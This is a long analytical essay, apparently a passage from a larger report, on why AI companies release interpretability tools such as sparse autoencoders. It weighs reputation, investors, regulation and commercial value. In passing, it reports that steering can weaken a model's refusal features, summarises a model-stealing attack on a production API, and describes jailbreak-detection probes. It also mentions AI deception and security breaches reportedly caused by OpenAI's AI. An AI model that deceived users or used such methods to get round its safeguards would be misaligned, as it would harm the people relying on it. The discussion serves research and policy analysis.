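A company could send a clearer signal by letting outsiders inspect its best model, because inspection is riskier for a careless company. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw in a careful company's model and a 50% chance in a careless company's, and the discovery would cost either company $10 million. The expected cost is $500,000 for the careful company and $5 million for the careless one. If a reputation for care is worth $2 million, only the careful company will take the risk.

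Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not released interpretability tools for their best models. Alibaba has come closer with Qwen-Scope, which covers models that its customers use. But anyone could already train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on those models to inspect them, so Qwen-Scope only saves people that work.

### Investors

A company knows far more about its own research than its shareholders do, partly because accounting rules treat research as an immediate expense and don't require companies to report what it produced. *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim, 2023) tests whether companies publish scientific papers partly to inform investors.

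Baruffaldi and colleagues studied 43 mergers and closures of brokerage houses between 2000 and 2010, through which 760 US companies lost some of their financial analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies' research. They compared the change in these companies' publications with the change at companies that the events did not affect. If the affected companies had gone from 20 papers a year to 23, say, and the others from 20 to 21, the researchers would attribute two papers to the loss of analysts. Simply checking whether companies with few analysts publish more would not have isolated this effect, since analysts may be drawn to companies that disclose a lot.

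The affected companies published 10.5% to 12.6% more papers as a result. Their research spending and patenting didn't change detectably, so they were probably disclosing a larger share of their research. The increase was as high as 23.5% among companies that had trouble raising money, and not significant among the others. Companies with little to lose from informing competitors also published up to 23% more, while those with a lot to lose barely responded.

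Investors seem to notice papers. In months when companies published more, they received more news coverage and more people searched for their stock on Google and Bloomberg, though this part of the study shows only a correlation. In *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value*, Simeth (2013) had earlier found that publications raised the market value of US companies.

Google, Meta and Alibaba resemble the companies that did not respond, because they have plenty of money and many analysts follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI have depended on outside capital, but both were private companies when they released the tools described above. Large investors in a private company can ask to see confidential results.

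Reputation is a plausible motive for Goodfire, a young company that needs investors. It gave away few secrets by publishing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It released the SAE in the same year that it raised $50 million, though that doesn't show that the SAE influenced anyone's decision to invest.

Even a company in Goodfire's position might impress investors more with a paper than with a tool. In IESE's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* (2023), Wehrheim calls a peer-reviewed paper "essentially an audited document", which investors can rely on without being experts. An SAE doesn't come with a comparable review, and most investors couldn't test one themselves.

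IESE also reports that in 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that OpenAI had used Google's published discoveries to create ChatGPT, and that Google would now keep findings private until they were in products. Google has still released two large interpretability suites since then. This fits the finding that companies disclose more when rivals can learn little from what they release, as with a dictionary for Gemma.

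### Scorecards and the informed public

Few people will ever use an SAE, but many may read that one AI company is safer than another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent source of such comparisons. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index partly to create what its summary calls "reputational pressure". Seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in these areas.

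Companies can earn credit for released tools under one indicator, technical AI safety research. This indicator counts the items in a list that Zach Stein-Perlman began for the website AI Lab Watch and the institute extended to the end of May 2026. The list includes papers, weights, code and data, but the institute notes that companies almost always publish the last three as part of a paper. A company that publishes a paper therefore probably adds little or nothing to its count by also releasing the tool.

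| Company | Safety research items | Grade for existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 28 | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | 9 | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0 | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | F | 0.87 |

The existential safety grade measures how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future AI systems, and it covers the research indicator and three others. Google has 12 more research items than OpenAI and has released far larger interpretability suites, but its grade is lower. Alibaba finished just behind Z.ai, another Chinese developer, which had no research items.

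Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. If they weighted the four indicators equally, a company that improved by a full letter grade on research would raise its overall score by 1/24 of a point, or about 0.04. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. Of the nine companies, only Alibaba would move up a place with a gain of 0.04.

Research as a whole may matter more than this suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored above the rest on existential safety only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. A D+ is 1.3 points higher than an F, which adds about 0.22 to the overall score. But the indicator for supporting outside researchers covers mentoring, funding and access to models. Google's entry lists its mentors and its research fund but not Gemma Scope. Alibaba gets credit in its entry for Qwen's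 downloadable weights, and DeepSeek's entry mentions the model copies it saved during training.

The Future of Life Institute also recommends ways for each company to raise its score, none of which involves releasing research tools. It advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability as the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", meaning that a tool might reveal that a model is deceiving its users without stopping it. Publishing a good whistleblowing policy would be an easier way for a company to improve its grade than releasing research tools.

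People who only read the news about the Index would have learned even less about interpretability tools. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the companies' weakened commitments. One scorecard can't measure a company's whole reputation, and researchers who use Gemma Scope may well think better of Google for it. But if Google wanted to look safer to the wider public, there were less expensive ways to do it than releasing a suite of SAEs.

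### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics suspect that companies get an undeserved benefit from "safetywashing". The term, modeled on "greenwashing", means visible safety work that improves a company's image without reducing risk. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied it to benchmarks. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become generally more capable, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A reviewer for the Index used the term for companies that market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

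For interpretability, the charge is that Google publishes a suite of tools for Gemma, people hear that Google is opening up the black box, and nothing changes in how Google tests or sells Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all released interpretability tools, and the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A company might hope that the tools would distract people from the changed pledges, but the overlap doesn't show that any company did. The charge could hold even if everyone involved were sincere, since sincere researchers' work can still benefit a company's image.

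The best reply to doubts about a company's motive is that outsiders can check and use a released tool regardless, as Wu and colleagues did when they used Gemma Scope to criticise SAEs. Critics can't do that with an advertisement about safety. A released tool is also harder to withdraw than a promise. Google can't recall Gemma Scope, but it did remove its pause commitment from later versions of its safety framework.

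This is a good defence of the tool, but it doesn't justify every impression people get from the tool. Gemma Scope could be excellent without giving a customer any evidence about whether Gemini is safe. The charge of image-building would be fair if Google cited the suite as a reason to trust Gemini, but it is much weaker if Google presents the suite as a contribution to research. Gemma Scope 2 would be an odd choice for image-building in any case, because Google also disclosed the cutback in SAE research in the announcement.

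### What European and American rules ask for

The EU rewards companies that sign and follow its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by letting them use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. These companies should also have less administrative work, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Releasing tools does little to earn goodwill with regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the code's 12 commitments, and none of the summaries mentions releasing research tools. Companies promise to document their models and have a copyright policy. Those whose models could pose large-scale risks also promise to assess and reduce those risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. They may also have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports.

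The code's safety chapter came from working groups led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. Its recitals, the introductory passages that explain its aims, are more encouraging. One notes the advantages of sharing "model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure", which could include an interpretability tool. Another says the chapter should encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety. A company could reasonably argue that Gemma Scope fits the spirit of these recitals, but the recitals don't require anyone to release anything.

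A recital on managing risk creates a less obvious incentive, because it says companies will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art. If attribution graphs became the best way to detect deception in a model, Anthropic's competitors might have to use them, and Anthropic would have a head start. Releasing its library makes this more likely, since other companies can test the method and regulators can see the results. But attribution graphs still give only a partial account of what a model does, so any such benefit is a long way off.

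The AI Act also exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, unless they pose large-scale risks. This gives companies a reason to release a model as open source, but not to publish SAEs for it.

The US government has shown more direct interest in interpretability. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a section called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a programme on these subjects with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It also proposes that the next national strategy for AI research give them priority.

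These proposals commit the government to supporting research and place no demands on developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* likewise classifies the plan as applying mainly to government, not the private sector. Companies could still benefit indirectly if university researchers with DARPA funding used their free tools. But that benefit belongs under R, and a company would get it even if no official had heard of the tools.

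California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lists provisions of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois under the relevant indicators, such as whistleblowing, but lists none under either of its indicators on safety research.

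### Whether goodwill explains any of the releases

Goodwill explains a company's release only if regulators welcome such releases, the company expected them to, and that expectation led it to publish something it would otherwise have kept private. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The White House plan gives interpretability research its own section, which is some evidence that officials value it. There is much less evidence that they value released tools, and a paper or blog post may influence policy debates just as well. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, quoted an Anthropic post about AI models being black boxes to argue that the plan still neglected the problem. That post was Anthropic's 2024 announcement that it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs it had not released.

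Goodwill also has limits. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a model the company had released days earlier. Anthropic had released its natural language autoencoders a month before the order, and it later got the highest score in the Index. Nobody can know whether the department would have been harsher with a company it liked less. But the department was apparently concerned about what Fable 5 could do, and tools for studying Llama or Gemma could not have answered that concern.

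Companies' expectations are harder to establish. Google's stated aims for its two suites concerned researchers, not regulators, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a company is unlikely to announce that it is trying to please regulators. Submissions to governments would be better evidence, especially any that a company wrote before deciding on a release. A company that cites a tool only after releasing it may have released it for other reasons.

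The claim that developers released these tools because they expected a reward from regulators has the weakest support. Google published the first Gemma Scope a year before the EU code and the White House plan appeared, and Anthropic published its circuit-tracing library about two months before them. Google may have been looking ahead, since the EU had already adopted the AI Act by then. But expecting a reward would have given Google a reason to expand its work on SAEs after 2024, and it cut that work back.

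The clearest sign of government influence on any of these releases is the reference to "socialist core values" in Alibaba's licence for Qwen-Scope, a phrase also used in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulation probably led Alibaba to restrict how people could use the tool, which is different from persuading it to release the tool.

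## What a release costs the developer and what is kept back

A release takes staff time, may help rivals, can disclose how a company's own models work, and gives people a tool they could misuse. Releasing is worthwhile for the developer only if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

In the invented example, preparation cost $250,000, enough to pay an engineer earning $500,000 a year for six months. That engineer would tidy the code, write instructions, agree a licence with the company's lawyers and answer users' questions. The release may cost the company more than the salary, because someone with these skills could be working on its main models instead.

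The files can also be very large. According to *Qwen-Scope*, each SAE for Qwen3.5-27B has about 82,000 features, and the encoder and decoder each use 5,120 numbers per feature. That makes about 840 million numbers for one layer and 54 billion for all 64 layers, twice as many as in the model itself. Alibaba released two such sets. Storage is cheap, however, and the files are on Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site.

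### Help to rivals

How much a company loses by helping rivals depends partly on its industry. Simeth and Raffo (2013), in *What makes companies pursue an Open Science strategy?*, matched a French innovation survey with the scientific publications of 2,512 manufacturing firms that did research. They found that firms' inclination to publish varied with how much knowledge spills over in their sector and how well patents and other legal tools protect inventions.

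In theory, good legal protection should encourage publishing, because a firm can describe an invention and still stop others from copying it. Spillovers could discourage publishing, because a firm loses more from each paper when rivals learn quickly, or encourage it, because a firm whose secrets leak anyway has less to lose by publishing them.

AI companies have weak legal protection for their training methods. Another company can read about a method and use it in private, and the inventor may never find out. This makes publishing a paper on training riskier than releasing a dictionary that describes only Gemma.

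Simeth and Raffo also found that firms were more likely to adopt academic norms if they needed outside scientific knowledge to innovate. Having academic partners was not a strong predictor. Google's interpretability team fits this pattern, since it built Gemma Scope 2 partly with methods from outside the company. But the study covered manufacturers, so it can't show how strong these effects are in AI.

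### What a dictionary would disclose about a closed model

Besides a model's width, the engineers' name for how many numbers it uses per token, a full suite of SAEs shows how many layers the model has. A common rule of thumb turns these two figures into an estimate of the number of parameters, N:

$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, so the rule gives 7.2 billion parameters, close to the true figure of about 8 billion. The rule greatly underestimates the size of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, which gives 2.4 billion. That is close to the roughly 3 billion parameters it uses per token, but far below its total of about 30 billion. A rival could use a suite for a closed model of this kind to estimate the computing needed per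 token, and so roughly what the model costs to run, but not its full size.

Even a model's width is sensitive. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by querying it through its public interface. They told OpenAI about the attack and left the number out of their paper. The attack also showed that keeping SAEs private isn't enough to keep a model's width secret.

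A list of labelled features might disclose more. Developers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it strongly, and those texts could come from private training data. A rival could also compare features from before and after fine-tuning to guess what the developer had trained the model to do.

### Misuse

The Qwen team acknowledges in *Qwen-Scope* that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. One difficulty is that steering works in both directions. The team could make a model repeat itself by strengthening certain features, and reduce repetition by weakening them. Someone could likewise try to weaken the features that lead a model to refuse harmful requests.

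However, anyone who has a model's weights can already remove much of its safety training by fine-tuning it. Releasing a dictionary for an open-weight model therefore probably adds little risk, and only the added risk belongs in the inequality. The added risk is also small for a closed model, because outsiders can't alter the activations of a model that runs on the company's servers. Misuse is thus a weak reason to withhold most dictionaries, although Goodfire did filter harmful features out of its SAEs.

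### Where developers draw the line

Developers release SAEs and transcoders for open-weight models and generally withhold those for proprietary ones. Some have still shown the public results from the tools they withheld. OpenAI's visualizer displays features from GPT-4 as well as from the open-weight GPT-2. Anthropic published a browser for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and in May 2024 it briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude that was fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one feature. None of these let people enter new text and see which features it activated.

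Companies seldom explain why they withhold things. Neel Nanda's explanation for the gaps in the first Gemma Scope was about data and code, and Goodfire's filtering was about harmful content. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have said publicly why they withhold dictionaries of their best models. The most likely reason is secrecy about those models, though there is also little demand for a dictionary that outsiders can't run.

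Google has restricted other research more visibly. A suite of interpretability tools for Gemma easily meets the 2023 product-first rule that IESE describes, because Google has normally released the model first. The six-month embargo reported in 2025 is stricter, but Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after Gemma 3, so even an embargo that began with the model's release would have ended by then. Outsiders don't know whether Google's reviewers considered the suite sensitive.

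Google may therefore be applying one standard to all its research, withholding whatever would help rivals build better models. Under that standard, it could release most interpretability tools for Gemma but might withhold an interpretability method that made training noticeably more effective.

### The debate over publishing interpretability findings

Some safety researchers have also argued for secrecy because they worry that understanding models will help people build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep their work private if they learned enough to advance the most capable systems.

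An interpretability finding had already helped with model design. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever token followed it then will follow it again. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested for this behaviour in state space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. The models did badly. The researchers then designed a new layer that passed the test, and models built with it came close to transformers at predicting text.

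People who favour publishing can reply that such cases are rare. Developers have improved their models mainly with more computing power, better data, and trial and error, none of which requires knowing what a feature means. Secrecy also does definite harm, because safety teams at other companies can't use or check work they haven't seen.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the decision to publish should depend on how much a piece of work would help alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first.

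This debate is more about findings than artifacts. Fu and colleagues needed a description of induction heads, not anyone's trained SAEs. A company that published such a finding but withheld its Gemma SAEs out of caution would be keeping back the less risky of the two.

### Alibaba's use of SAEs in training

The training experiments in *Qwen-Scope* are a more recent test of whether interpretability improves models. One of them addressed unwanted language switching. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good answers but never tells it directly that slipping into Chinese is wrong. The Qwen team found that Chinese features become gradually stronger over the tokens before a switch, so it added a penalty to the training loss:

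$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_s \max(0,\ f_s - \alpha_s)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. For each Chinese feature s, f_s is its strength before the SAE applies its cut-off, and α_s is its average strength in the language of the training text. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. If a Chinese feature has an average strength of 0.5 in English text, a token where it reaches 2.0 adds 1.5λ to the loss, and a token where it is 0.3 adds nothing.

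The results given earlier for this method came from the larger of two training sets. The table shows the share of answers with unwanted switching after training on the smaller set, which has about 110,000 examples. "Best alternative" is the better of two other methods the team tried.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best alternative | SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.68% | 0.49% | 0.31% |
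| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.23% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.83% | 0.67% | 0.62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.05% |

The SAE method did best in five of the six cases, though its lead on Chinese was small for the larger model. As a side effect, it lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 2.1 points on MMLU (general knowledge) and 2.9 on HellaSwag (common sense) compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised its score on a coding test by 2.4.

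Models also sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. The team couldn't safely penalise the features involved, because they are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as restating the choices in a multiple-choice question. Instead, the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score well. Models rarely get stuck, so few of these answers would normally contain the fault that training was meant to discourage. The team therefore strengthened the repetition features in one answer per prompt, so that the model would get stuck more often and learn to avoid it.

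The team tested three models on about 10,000 prompts not used in training. The share of answers with endless repetition dropped sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The team shows these rates in a graph but doesn't give exact figures. On a multilingual mathematics test, the three models gained 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points over their scores before reinforcement learning, whereas the ordinary method changed them by −0.3, +0.8 and +1.1. All three got slightly worse at following instructions, by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

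A third experiment used features to generate safety training data for Qwen3-8B. The team replaced half of 8,000 safety examples with new ones that activated chosen safety features, and the model's combined safety score rose from 71.75 to 77.75. The gain came entirely from the model refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5%, down from 34.5%), while attacks with harmful prompts succeeded slightly more often (24%, up from 22%).

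These results support the critics' view that interpretability can help companies build better products. They are weaker evidence that interpretability speeds up progress towards much more powerful AI, because the methods mostly correct particular faults. The Qwen team had first tried using steering to generate better answers for the model to learn from, but steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that needed several precise steps.

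### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

The price OpenAI apparently considered paying for an interpretability company is another sign of commercial value. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 100 times what Goodfire raised from investors, including Anthropic, in its 2025 funding round. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without selling to OpenAI.

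OpenAI and Goodfire agreed to work together instead. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three outside groups, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but in the text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that Goodfire "will also publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses".

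Goodfire's promise of "learnings and findings" is vague compared with Apollo's. Apollo plans two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Goodfire's terms may be similar, but that phrase could mean anything from a detailed study to a few general lessons, and it doesn't commit Goodfire to releasing an SAE or any other artifact.

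Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though a welcome kind. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Even so, Goodfire will be able to study models that no public release covers.

### Whether commercial value reduces openness

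As a tool becomes more valuable, a company loses more by letting rivals have it. In the invented example, the company released its SAEs when there was a 5% chance of losing $6 million to a rival. If the possible loss rose above $13 million and nothing else changed, the company would keep them private.

But the gains from a release can rise too, depending on what the company sells. Alibaba wants people to build on Qwen, so a method that makes Qwen easier to improve may attract customers even if rivals copy it. Goodfire sells interpretability itself, and customers won't pay for what they can get free. It gave away SAEs in 2025 but has since closed its public interface and started working inside OpenAI. As interpretability becomes more commercially valuable, specialists like Goodfire will probably become more secretive, while companies with open-weight models may continue to release tools for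 them.

If an interpretability method gave a closed model from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI a clear advantage, the company would have the same reason to withhold it as any other valuable training method. Outside researchers would then get tools for older ideas and learn about the best new ones late, if at all. Google released Gemma Scope 2 after its team had lost much of its interest in SAEs, which is consistent with this pattern.

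Openness may also have helped Goodfire become valuable. During the talks, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argued publicly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Altman might have heard about a former colleague's ideas anyway, but most customers would find it harder to judge a startup that publishes nothing.

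Once Anthropic is listed on the stock market, its shareholders will have little power to make it publish less. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose includes no commitment to publish research. Directors could cite it to defend giving away a valuable safety tool or withholding a finding that might help others build dangerous models.

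## Whether the stated safety motive can be told apart from self-interest

Developers say they release these tools and artifacts to help other people make AI safer. When Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope in 2024, they said they hoped it would lead to better safeguards against false statements by models and deception by AI agents. Anthropic introduced its circuit-tracing library by citing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how far our understanding of AI lags behind its abilities.

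Statements of a safety motive are easy to make, but they may well be true. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said he wanted research that helps the arrival of AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people) go well. Many people chose to work on interpretability for that reason.

A developer has a safety motive for a release if it expects the release to reduce the harm that AI does to other people, and counts that as a reason in itself. The inequality for a purely selfish company then needs another term:

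$$H + S + R + P + G + V > C + L_{\text{rivals}} + L_{\text{misuse}}$$

V is the most the developer would pay for that reduction in harm if it got nothing else in return. If safer AI also helps the developer sell its products, that gain counts toward the other terms.

A sincere safety motive can make no difference to whether a company releases its work. In the invented base case, the company gained $1 million from a release that cost it $650,000, so it would go ahead whether V was zero or $500,000. In the variant where a paper alone attracted the same recruits, the gains from the release fell to $600,000, so the company would go ahead only if V exceeded $50,000. The released files would be the same in both cases, so outsiders couldn't tell from them whether the safety motive had affected the decision.

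### Researchers, managers and the company

A developer is made up of several groups, and the researchers are usually the ones who propose a release. They may want to help others, get credit for their work, or see people use something they spent a year building. Most would probably find it hard to say how much each reason mattered.

The managers who approve a release may need much less of a motive. If a tool reveals little to rivals and the lawyers don't object, a manager can agree because there is no good reason to refuse. Others may agree because the release helps a product. The announcement of the first Gemma Scope thanks 24 people besides the research team, its advisers and Neuronpedia's staff, some of whom worked on Gemma itself. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (2024), a post on Google's developer blog, presented the suite as one of several Gemma releases and as a step towards more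 accountable AI. The release could therefore fairly be described as a research tool, a product feature and an example of corporate responsibility.

A company doesn't care about safety in the way a person does, because its budgets, review rules and legal duties determine which proposals go ahead. Google's interpretability team has said it has a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact as it sees fit. If so, employees can propose a release for altruistic reasons while the company merely tolerates it. The stated motive would then be true, but outsiders could infer little from it about what the company would do if such releases became expensive.

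### What each motive would lead a developer to do

Motives are easier to tell apart from a developer's behaviour over several years than from any one release. The table shows the behaviour to expect if a single motive were decisive.

| Decisive motive | Choice of model | Timing | Licence | Maintenance | Once the strategic benefit has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mission | The models that pose the most risk, whoever made them | As soon as the tool is useful | Open to everyone, including rivals' safety teams | Lasts while safety researchers need the tool | Releases continue |
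| Hiring | Any model that shows off the staff's skill | When the company is recruiting | Matters little | Fades once staff have their credit | Releases stop when recruiting in the field stops |
| Standard-setting | The company's own open models, or any model that suits its method | Soon after the model comes out | Permissive | Strong while the standard is in contention | Releases stop |
| Outside research | Models similar to the company's products | When the company has problems it wants solved | Free for research at least | Lasts while the results are useful | Releases stop when the company loses interest in the method |
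| Public reputation | Famous models and very large suites | Alongside a product launch or bad news | Matters little | Weak, since most publicity comes at the launch | Releases stop when the press loses interest |
| Goodwill with regulators | Models that worry officials | Before an important decision | Open enough to mention to officials | Lasts until the decision | Releases stop |

Some columns are much more informative than others. Suppose an outsider thinks safety and standard-setting are equally likely to be the decisive motive for a release. A permissive licence is about as likely under either motive, so the odds stay at one to one. But suppose the company keeps releasing tools for a method it no longer has a stake in. If the outsider thinks this has a 60% chance under the safety motive and a 20% chance under standard-setting, the odds become three to one in favour of safety. This makes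 the last column the most informative, though few companies have yet reached that stage with an interpretability tool. Google is the closest.

### Google's release after its retreat from SAEs

In March 2025, nine months before Gemma Scope 2 came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google's team wrote that they would put SAE research aside, at least for the short term. They had been testing whether SAEs could match simpler methods at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (phrasings that trick a model into complying).

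The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to rewrite a dangerous request in capital letters. The team expected a detector built on a few SAE features to work best on unfamiliar prompts, because an ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation and might pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

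The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. Detectors with five or more sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did nearly as well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

SAEs did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. But simpler methods might have caught this too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on Gemma Scope, co-wrote the paper.

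Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the Google team had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, so the result was stronger evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of flaws in SAEs. Nanda replied that the experiment was only one reason for the change. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, they had a growing list of known flaws, and their few successes seemed niche.

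The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had somewhat over-invested in them. It also wrote that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and thought they were still worth having for investigating strange behaviour. In the December talk, Nanda called them "pretty great" for generating hypotheses about something nobody understands yet, but said they work less well than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

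Google released Gemma Scope 2 that same month. All six people who wrote its technical paper had also signed the March post, so this wasn't a case of believers overruling sceptics. There are at least four possible explanations.

It is unlikely that the team released the suite because it had already built most of it and finishing was cheap. Gemma 3 came out in the same month as the team's post, so Google probably did most of the training afterwards. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. The technical paper by McDougall and colleagues is dated 16 September, by which time Google must have spent much of the money. Sunk cost may explain why Google didn't abandon the suite that autumn, but it doesn't explain why Google started it.

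In its earlier work, the team had found that SAEs for chat models improve when trained on the models' own conversations, and it used this approach for Gemma Scope 2. The March post also included a new way of discouraging features that are active too often, which the team had tried but didn't claim was better than the usual method. When a reader questioned it, a team member answered that they would have checked it further if they were continuing with SAEs, but "thought it better to release it than not", an attitude that can lead people to publish without much of a strategy.

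One possible motive is service to the community. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they built the suite in response to a surge of outside work with SAEs, and that the quality of research done with the first suite had encouraged them. The timing fits this account well. Releasing more SAEs is also largely consistent with the team's earlier complaint that the field has too many, because that complaint was mainly about effort spent on improving them. The team thought that anyone who already had trained transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool, and Google could do the expensive training once for everyone.

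The wish to promote Gemma may be why managers were happy to approve Gemma Scope 2, but it probably isn't why anyone proposed it. Google's Gemma pages still present Gemma Scope as part of the product family, and the 2025 announcement mentions a Gemma-based model that helped to find a possible cancer therapy, although Gemma Scope 2 doesn't cover that model. However, a nine-month delay is poor marketing. Google's website also files the 2024 announcement under "Models" and the 2025 one under "Responsibility & Safety", which is a small sign that promotion had become less important.

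The researchers may have had personal reasons for the release. Those who had spent most of 2024 on SAEs may have wanted to leave the work in good order, and McDougall, who wrote the ARENA exercises that would use the new suite, may have wanted better tools for students. The evidence can't separate these wishes from a wish to serve the community, and there may be no sharp line between them, since better tools would both satisfy the teacher and help the students.

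Most plausibly, researchers wanted to help other researchers, and Google let them release the suite because it was good for Gemma and revealed little to rivals. The two announcements fit this account. The researchers' own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, acknowledges that they had cut back their SAE research, while the company's announcement omits this.

That is fairly good evidence that the researchers, at least, wanted to help. It is weaker evidence about Google's motives, because the suite took a lot of computing but its cost may have been small relative to Google's other spending.

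### Anthropic's library for other companies' models

Anthropic's circuit-tracing library runs on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba but not on Claude. This could be self-interested, a way to invite the public to look for problems in competitors' models while protecting Anthropic's own. But it also fits a safety motive, because Anthropic put staff time into a tool that helps people study models it earns nothing from.

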